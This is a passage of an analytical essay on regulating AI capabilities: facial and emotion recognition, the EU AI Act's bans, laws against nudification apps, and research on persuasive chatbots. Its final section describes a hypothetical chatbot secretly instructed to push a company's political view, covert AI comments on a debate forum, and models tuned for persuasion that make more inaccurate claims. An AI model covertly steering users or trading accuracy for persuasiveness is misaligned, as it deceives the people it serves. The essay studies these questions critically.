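| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | More than 300,000 | 962 arrests |
| Western Australia Police, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 | 122 arrests |
| British Transport Police, London stations | More than 330,000 | 1 | More than 330,000 | No correct alerts |
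| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 0 | None recorded | 61 correct alerts |

The error rate depends heavily on whether one divides the mistakes by the number of faces or the number of alerts. In Western Australia, the nine mistakes were 0.00065% of the faces but 3.08% of the 292 alerts, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026). The system at the London stations had about the same error rate per face as the Metropolitan Police's, but its only alert was false because it found nobody on its watchlist. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate, but at London's error rate one would expect only about 0.6 false alarms among 180,000 faces, so having none is not surprising. The figures also leave out any wanted people who walked past undetected, whom the police cannot count during an ordinary deployment.

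London's system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is convincing depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If a quarter were, this would happen about one time in 2,400.

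Errors are a more serious problem when police search for a face after the event, using an image such as a still from a security camera. Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know such matches were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes officers in Florida who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest when they should have treated them as leads.

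These complaints are contingent, because better software would reduce the errors and better training would stop officers from relying on a match alone. But the low error rates from live cameras are no evidence that later searches are equally reliable, because the pictures are often worse and officers can no longer look at the person.

### The case for an outright ban

Hartzog, an American law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, made the best-known case for a ban in their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They called the technology "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". People cannot easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold millions of named photographs, and cameras are cheap and widespread.

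Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, argue for treating faces differently from fingerprints, which the police have collected for more than a century, because police can photograph many faces at once, from a distance, without anyone noticing. By their figures, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but had only 145 million fingerprint records. The private company Clearview AI had collected another three billion faces from the internet without asking the people pictured.

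Selinger and Hartzog expect these problems to remain even at 100% accuracy. They think an accurate system may be more dangerous, because officials will find it irresistible and use it more often. People may stay away from a protest or a place of worship for fear of ending up on a government list. Officers who want to silence a journalist can look for a minor offence to use as a pretext. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 and held for almost 30 hours, said he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate.

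Using minor offences as pretexts is expected misuse, and honest officers would not do it. The fear of attending a protest is closer to an unavoidable wrong, since people may feel it even when every officer follows the rules. But that fear depends on what people believe about the cameras. Western Australia's police said their system immediately blurred and deleted the faces of people who were not on the list, and people who trusted this might be less afraid. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". That objection would still apply if the software were perfect. Guariglia adds that the police have repeatedly shown they cannot be trusted with the technology, an objection that would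 weaken if they became more trustworthy.

In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog gives a reason to ban the technology rather than write good rules for it. He uses "obscurity" to mean, roughly, the protection people get in public from being hard to identify. He argues that even harmless uses make people accustomed to facial recognition, and that American law then makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable. On this argument, even unlocking a phone with one's face matters, because it makes the next use seem normal.

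London's experience gives this argument some support. The Metropolitan Police first tested live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and have used it routinely since 2020, at first from vans. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they tried cameras fixed to lampposts and other structures in Croydon, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The police have extended the technology as they became used to it. But they had no strict legal limit to overcome, so London's experience doesn't show whether such a limit would hold.

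Selinger and Hartzog's preferred remedy is less sweeping than their description of the danger. The American bill they supported in 2020 would have banned federal agencies from using face recognition and withheld some money from states and cities that did not do the same. It restricted only government use, so companies could have continued to build the software. IBM voluntarily went further and left the face recognition business altogether, while Amazon only stopped selling to the police for a year.

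### The comparison with plutonium

Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, makes a stronger claim about the technology itself. Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, considers face recognition "intrinsically socially toxic" regardless of what its makers intend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Racism has long worked by reducing people's bodies to a few measurable features and ranking people by them.
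2. Face recognition has to assign numbers to faces and compare them.
3. It therefore encourages racial classification, even if it makes no technical errors.
4. Its benefits are small, because other methods usually do the same job as well.
5. Governments should therefore ban it for almost all practical purposes.

Stark would treat face recognition like plutonium, which powers some space probes but shouldn't be used to heat a house when safer methods work. He would allow a few closely supervised uses, such as helping visually impaired people, but sees using face recognition for ordinary policing as similar to demolishing an office block with a nuclear weapon.

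The third step is the weakest. A program can decide whether two photographs show the same person without putting anyone in a racial category, and Stark accepts that not every reduction of people to a few features is racist. Some software does use racial categories. Stark mentions FaceApp, which released filters labelled "Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian". But altering a selfie is a different function from identifying a suspect, and lawmakers can ban one without the other.

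Stark also cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender performed worst on women with darker skin. Guessing gender is again a different function. The complaint about unequal errors is contingent, like Miller's complaint about the camera that failed to follow a black man's face. Stark does not rely on it, since he thinks a technically perfect system would still be irredeemably discriminatory. His stronger example is China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A government that already persecutes a group can do so more efficiently if it can identify the group's members on every street. That is a serious danger, but it comes from the government's aims and does not show that comparing faces is racist in itself.

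The comparison with plutonium is also an imperfect guide to regulation. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count the places that make it, but anyone can copy software. Large databases of named faces and networks of cameras are harder to hide than software, so a law regulating them is more likely to work than one regulating the program that compares faces.

### The case for regulated use

Supporters of police face recognition point to the people it finds. More than a quarter of the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests were for violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. In Western Australia, the cameras also led officers to ten people whose welfare they wanted to check. A search for a missing child is the most persuasive example, because a few hours may matter and officers cannot memorise every face in a railway station.

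European Union legislators used this reasoning in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In its introductory recitals, which accompany Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, they accept that live face recognition by police may make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling, but they allow it in narrowly defined cases where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. On this view, the danger comes from the breadth of the search, which a judge can limit in advance.

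British courts have also examined the rules the police follow. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken human rights law, mainly because the rules did not make clear enough who could be on a watchlist, but it did not find the interference with people's privacy disproportionate. The Metropolitan Police later defeated a legal challenge to its use of live facial recognition, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. If a police force can fix the problem by writing better rules, the courts are treating the objection as contingent on how the technology is used.

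The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests, but that number overstates the benefit because the police would have found some of these people anyway. The force says crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier. That is encouraging, but crime can fall for many reasons, and a useful test would compare Croydon with similar areas without the cameras. The benefit also depends on whom the police were looking for, and 37 of the arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, which may be serious or minor.

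A search for one abducted child, for a few hours and with a judge's permission, seems much easier to defend than a standing watchlist of thousands. The disagreement with Hartzog and Selinger is mostly about whether allowing such searches would lead to such watchlists. They could grant that the search is justified and still oppose it, because the police need the cameras and software before the child disappears and will still have them afterwards.

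### Reading emotions from faces

Emotion recognition software usually detects facial movements, such as a frown or a smile, and labels them "angry" or "happy", for example. Call centres have used it to track their workers' feelings, and schools could use it to monitor pupils. This labelling rests partly on an older psychological theory that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, which is the same everywhere in the world.

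In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of the evidence in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies considerably between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, or none, so someone who scowls may be angry or may be concentrating.

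This limits even a program that reads faces perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that call centre workers are angry in 100 of every 1,000 moments and scowl in 30 of those. They also scowl in 90 of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating or the line is bad. A program that spots every scowl and reports it as anger would be right 30 times out of 120. Better cameras and a stricter threshold, which help a lot with face recognition, would not solve this, because the program has not misread any faces. It would need other evidence, such as what the worker says or how she usually looks.

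Later studies have had mixed results. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined the results of studies that had recorded both what people felt and what their faces did. On average, the complete expression that the theory predicts appeared in only about 13% of cases, or 23% when they included partial expressions. That year Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, around the world.

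These findings are compatible. People may smile at weddings everywhere, even though a smile is weak evidence that a particular guest is happy. Cowen's study shows that software can find patterns in expressions across large numbers of people. But it measured the situations people were in, not their feelings, so it doesn't show that an employer could use such software to tell whether a particular worker is angry at a given moment.

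Regulators are sceptical of emotion recognition. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government states in *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is more cautious. Its *Prohibited practices* notes that the technology's accuracy is often doubted, and cites the AI Act's concern that emotional expressions vary between cultures and situations, and within one person over time.

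### If emotion recognition did work

A future system might overcome the scientific objection by combining faces, voices and words well enough. An employer could then know whenever a worker was bored, resentful or afraid. Most jobs already require people to control which feelings they show, and workers accept this partly because they can keep what they feel private. A working system would take away that privacy and let the employer punish people merely for feeling annoyed.

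Consent is a weak protection here, because a worker who refuses may lose their job and a pupil usually cannot leave the school. But the same software might help somebody who finds faces hard to read, or a therapist whose patient has asked for it. The remaining objection is therefore to emotion recognition by people with power over the person they are watching, and it does not show that the capability is wrong wherever it exists.

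The EU ban follows this second objection more closely than the first. It applies only to workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. These limits make more sense as a response to unequal power, which is also how the Bundesnetzagentur explains them, than as a response to unreliable software. An unreliable emotion detector is no better in a shop than in an office, and it may do more damage in a hospital. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

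### Selling and using under Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU forbids outright. The list includes undressing apps and some forms of manipulation. Four of its bans concern faces or other bodily data, and they cover different stages between the seller and the user:

| Forbidden practice | Does the ban cover selling? | Does it cover use? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
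| Building face databases by untargeted scraping, point (e) | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, point (f) | Yes | Yes | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by bodily data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, point (g) | Yes | Yes | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for law enforcement |
| Live identification in public places for law enforcement, point (h) | No | Yes | Three kinds of search |

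Untargeted scraping means collecting faces from the internet or security cameras without looking for particular people. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that posting a photograph on social media is not consent to including it in a face recognition database, and that following a website's instructions to automated collectors does not make scraping lawful. This ban is the closest of the four to a capability restriction. A company may still write software that compares faces, but it may not build the indiscriminate collection that would let its customers identify almost anyone. The ban does not cover a police database of driving licence photographs, because the photographs were not scraped from the internet or security cameras.

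The ban on emotion inference also covers selling, but it depends heavily on purpose. A company may sell a system for use in therapy but may not sell the same system to a call centre for monitoring its staff. The ban therefore resembles the rule for chlorine in the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the ban on victim-triggered mines. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* similarly describes the bans in general as covering situations where somebody applies an otherwise lawful system to a forbidden practice. Point (g) forbids inferring a person's race from a face but does not forbid recognising the face, a distinction Stark would reject.

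The ban on live identification by the police covers only use. A company may build such a system, advertise it and sell it to a police force, even in a country where nobody may lawfully use it. This follows from the exceptions. If the police may use the system to find a kidnapped child, somebody has to be allowed to make and sell it. Point (h) applies only when all its conditions are met, so it does not cover a shop that scans its customers or a detective who searches last week's recordings. Data protection law and other parts of the AI Act may still restrict them.

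### Exceptions and enforcement

The police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The remaining exception is for finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing such searches, and a state may choose a stricter law or none. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, which must strictly limit the time, place and people the search covers. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. In an emergency they can start the search first and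 request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based on the system's output alone.

These rules would probably prevent a police force in the EU from copying the Croydon pilot, since every search needs a specific target and some of the people arrested in Croydon may not have been suspected of serious enough crimes. The force would also struggle to justify using the cameras for routine contact with registered sex offenders, as Western Australia's police did, unless one of the listed purposes applied. A lawful search for one person still scans everyone who walks past. The rules limit how often and why police can do this, but they do not remove the capability.

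The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also calls enforcement highly fragmented. In Denmark, for example, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) oversees the bans on scraping and emotion inference, while the data protection authority oversees the ban on sorting people by bodily data. In September 2026, the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for forbidden practices, including some in telemarketing.

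According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several European data protection authorities used older law against scraping between 2022 and 2024, imposing large fines on Clearview AI for violations connected with face recognition. Those cases concerned what one company had done with people's data. Article 5 also lets regulators act against a company that sells the scraping tool.

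## Apps that make nude images of real people

Undressing apps are probably the strongest candidate in AI for a capability whose ordinary function is wrong, because an app that works properly produces a sexual image of somebody who never agreed to one. Face recognition can help police find a missing child, and millions of people unlock their phones with it, but undressing apps have no comparable everyday use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that up to 95% of online deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) are non-consensual pornography, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

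### From Grok to the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock*). The ban on undressing apps entered the package later, after public anger about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had gained a feature for editing images on the social network X. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than nude, so we can't tell from the estimate how many of these images would break the later ban.

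Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) also links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The European Parliament added the ban to its amendments in March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal with the member states on 7 May. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applies from 2 December.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the package, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps affect people "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". He objects to the apps' purpose, but legislators did not make humiliation a condition of the ban, so a company that made such images purely for its customers' private enjoyment would also break it.

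### Purpose, safeguards and use

The operative text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is about AI systems, although the European Commission summarised the measure on 2 December as a ban on certain content. The regulation adds two points to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, made without explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

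Companies and users can break the ban in three ways:

- **Purpose.** A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the ban if making this material is the system's "intended purpose".
- **Missing safeguards.** A provider also breaks it if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or capabilities, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
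- **Use.** A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it "for the purpose of" making this material.

The EU rule on safeguards comes closest to a judgement about design. It can apply to a company that never wanted anyone to make such images, whereas the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons depends on what the holder intends. But a system that can make the images is lawful if it has adequate safeguards. Legislators also state in the recitals that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The restriction begins when a provider releases the system or puts it into service.

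The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it sufficiently. The standard will therefore rise as safeguards improve, so a system that complies today may not comply in two years.

### Britain's two offences

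British legislators created separate criminal offences for tools that make child abuse imagery and tools that make fake intimate images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing, which may be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but in July the official text still listed this offence as not yet in force.

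Section 99 of the same *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making "purported intimate images", which only appear to show the person. It has been in force since 29 June and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Someone commits the offence if a reasonable person would consider that they are making, adapting or supplying the tool for this use, so a developer cannot avoid liability simply by denying that intention.

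| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Forbidden acts | Does consent matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, intimate images | Intended purpose or missing safeguards | Putting it on the market or into service, and using it for this purpose | Yes | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU, child abuse imagery | Intended purpose or missing safeguards | The same | No | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
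| UK, intimate images | A reasonable person would consider it made, adapted or supplied for this use | Making, adapting, supplying or offering it | Yes, through a defence | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK, child abuse imagery | Somebody made or adapted it for this use | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering it | No | Not in force in July 2026 |

The British possession offence goes furthest towards treating a capability as wrong in itself, because a person could commit it by keeping a program that nobody ever runs. The law provides defences for police work, the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom, and for people who received the program unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. But the offence still depends on what somebody made or adapted the program for. A general image model probably doesn't qualify just because a criminal could misuse it,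 in the same way that a laser rangefinder doesn't count as a blinding weapon because a soldier could blind someone with it.

### An app, a general model and an open model

A single-purpose app is the simplest case. The company that sells it in the EU is liable because of the app's intended purpose. If the company says it meant the app only for consenting adults, but the app accepts a photograph of anyone, the rule on missing safeguards applies instead. In Britain, the app's makers and suppliers can both be guilty, and so can a company director who agreed to the offence or connived at it.

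The person who uses the app may fall outside the EU ban, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal, non-professional activity. Making a fake nude of a colleague for private use is therefore a matter for national criminal law. In Britain, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult became an offence on 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

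The EU provider of a **general image model with weak safeguards** is liable if ordinary users can repeatedly produce the forbidden images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider must also correct reported misuse. Three million images in 11 days would make it very hard to call the outcome unforeseeable, at least after the first day. A design studio does nothing wrong by using the same model to draw furniture, however poor the safeguards are, or by producing a forbidden image by accident.

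British law is less clear about general image models. A reasonable person would not normally think that a company supplies one so that people can make fake nudes. They might think so if the company advertised that ability, or perhaps if it knew that many customers were using the model this way and did nothing. A merely careless developer is at greater legal risk under the EU's rule on safeguards.

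An open model that others adapt is the hardest case, because the original developer cannot control copies of the model after publishing its weights. Someone who adapts the model into an undressing app and offers it in the EU is the provider of that app and liable for its purpose. Whether the original developer is also liable depends largely on how much work the adaptation took. If it required substantial retraining, the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" protects the developer. If users only had to delete a few lines of code, as with the filter on early versions of Stable Diffusion, it probably doesn't. Under the recitals, a provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals mention open-source releases, which a developer cannot recall.

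The ban may also miss some open models because it covers AI systems, and a bare file of weights is arguably only a model. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. British law avoids this difficulty by using the word "thing", and both British offences cover adapting as well as making. A website that hosts the adapted file has a defence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out.

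### A consenting adult

The neutralist's best reply is that a consenting adult could use the app on a photograph of herself. The program and the picture might be the same as in a case of abuse, yet nobody would be wronged. The wrong must therefore lie in the missing consent, which is a fact about people and not software.

This reply seems right about the capability. EU legislators accept it, and give virtual clothes fittings and medical simulations as examples of lawful uses. Doctors may make nude depictions of a patient who cannot consent if diagnosis or treatment requires it. The reply fails for images of child sexual abuse, because a child cannot consent to them. The exceptions there are for activities such as criminal investigations and testing a system's safeguards.

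The reply is weaker as a defence of the app. Suppose two companies sell apps with the same image model. One accepts any photograph, while the other first asks the person in the photograph to prove who she is and agree. A consenting adult can use either app, so the missing check most benefits people who don't have consent.

Some consenting adults would also benefit from the lack of an identity check, because they would rather not show an undressing app their passport. This concern is reasonable, and it may justify the missing check well enough that the app doesn't pass Miller's test for embodied values. But it hardly justifies letting strangers upload anybody's picture when the developer could instead look for a more private check or not sell the app.

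A neutralist might point out that cameras don't check consent either, and few people think this makes them badly designed. But most photographs wrong nobody, while most of the demand for an undressing app presumably comes from people who want pictures of someone else, since an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The fault in the design therefore depends partly on who the customers are. The neutralist can still call it the developer's negligence rather than a bad value in the app, but either way the developer should have built something different.

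Legislators have treated the lack of a consent check as a fault. The European Union expects providers of systems intended for intimate images to distribute those systems in a way that lets providers reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. In Britain, a developer has a defence if it can prove it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Asking users to tick a box saying they have permission would probably not be enough, because they could lie. Even a good check may not reveal that a partner pressured someone into agreeing.

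### The free-speech objection

xAI has made the free-speech case against such laws in Minnesota, where legislators passed their own ban in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. The law covers AI tools that add a realistic "intimate part" to an image that did not show one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued in July. It called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", as CBS News reports, and Fortune (2026) adds that it objected to a definition of intimate parts that covers parts people routinely show in public.

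The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that because xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it, xAI had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed its constitutional ones. The state argued that xAI had in effect conceded that many applications were constitutional. This is a good argument against striking down the entire law, but it doesn't show that every application is acceptable.

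On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide the constitutional question. An appeals court has since temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

EU legislators accept that their ban interferes with free expression but consider the interference justified and narrow. The ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it doesn't cover cartoons, consensual images or edits that don't increase nudity or explicitness. It still prohibits some satire, such as a realistic nude of a prime minister riding a dragon, because the person has to look real but the scene does not. The satirist can draw a caricature instead, so the loss seems small compared with what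 the ban protects.

### Small sites and small fines

The practical objection is that the worst sellers will ignore the ban. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Of those 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the women members. The 50 include members with weaker connections, such as leftover search results. The researchers found manipulated images that were still online for eight members. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing app beside a politician's biography or portrait. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad, while the EU's strongest duties for platforms apply only to the largest ones.

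The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It is harder for national authorities to find an anonymous seller and collect the fine. The fines may also do little to deter small sellers. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, rather than the higher, as Jarovsky notes. A seller with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore risk at most €14,000. A prison sentence is a stronger deterrent if the police can reach the seller.

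Shultz and colleagues propose duties for the businesses that these sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. This wouldn't stop someone who already has an adapted model on their own computer, but it would make the apps harder to find and less profitable. Large companies also respond to laws like these. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI changed Grok in Minnesota after the state's ban took effect, before the judge had ruled.

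For now, companies in the EU have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began to apply, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

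## Chatbots that persuade

Few people would miss undressing apps. Persuasion is much harder to give up, because chatbots persuade people with the same skills that make them useful teachers, such as knowing many facts and answering objections patiently. Anyone who wants to restrict persuasive chatbots therefore has to decide which ways of changing somebody's mind are wrong.

### Two accounts of manipulation

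In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) instead define manipulation as hidden influence. On the simplest version of their account, someone manipulates you if they try to steer your decision without your noticing, even if everything they tell you is true.

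Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to help her plan next year's wages. The company that runs the chatbot opposes a higher minimum wage and has secretly instructed it to argue against one whenever the subject comes up. The chatbot draws up her plan and mentions two sound studies that found job losses in cafés. She reads them and changes her mind about the minimum wage.

On Simon's account this looks like persuasion, because she got true, relevant reasons and could have rejected them. On the hidden-influence account it is manipulation, because she thought she was getting help with a budget and didn't know anyone was trying to change her politics.

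Someone who prefers Simon's account could reply that hiding the company's aim is also a kind of deception. That would bring the two accounts closer together but also count many ordinary speakers as manipulators, since people rarely announce all their motives. A better reply is that the chatbot probably left out equally good studies that found no job losses. If so, it misled her, which is wrong on both accounts. But if the two studies fairly represent the evidence, the disagreement remains. The hidden-influence account seems to explain better why she might still feel wronged, since she would have read the studies more critically if she had known who wanted her to see them.

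Other cases are easier to judge. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of covert AI agents in a field experiment that University of Zurich researchers abandoned. The researchers had posted AI-written comments in an online debating forum without permission. Forum members expected to argue with each other, not with researchers' software. The comments deceived them about who was speaking and hid the experiment, so both accounts can count this as manipulation, however good the arguments were.

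Neither account depends on whether the influence works, so measuring how persuasive a chatbot is can't show by itself that it manipulates people.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged nine minutes. The persuasive effect was the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

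Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. In their more successful method, a separate model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's rating. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The separate model works rather like the artificial conscience in the text games, except that it scores replies by their effect on the listener and not by whether they are harmful. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, but only about 0.6 points on average to that of commercial models. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop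 from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point, although many people had feared that personalised arguments would be especially powerful.

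Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. About 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate overall, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The model that picked the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average setting.

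The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces as many supporting facts as it can may run out of true ones.

These results suggest that the training target and the instructions matter more than the size of the model, but they don't rule out that a model can become persuasive without anyone intending it. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and the company may have made its chatbot more persuasive while trying to improve something else.

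### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The AIs were ordinary commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, told to argue with information. The human persuaders competed for prizes, with £1,000 for the best performer in most groups. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on the same 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

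| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
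| AI models | 6 | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

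The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

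This makes Simon's distinction harder to apply. The median chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so at 37 claims per conversation, the listener would get a new claim about every 23 seconds. The listener could in principle inspect each claim, but almost nobody could check them all during the chat. A chatbot could therefore persuade by giving reasons while making it very difficult for people to evaluate them.

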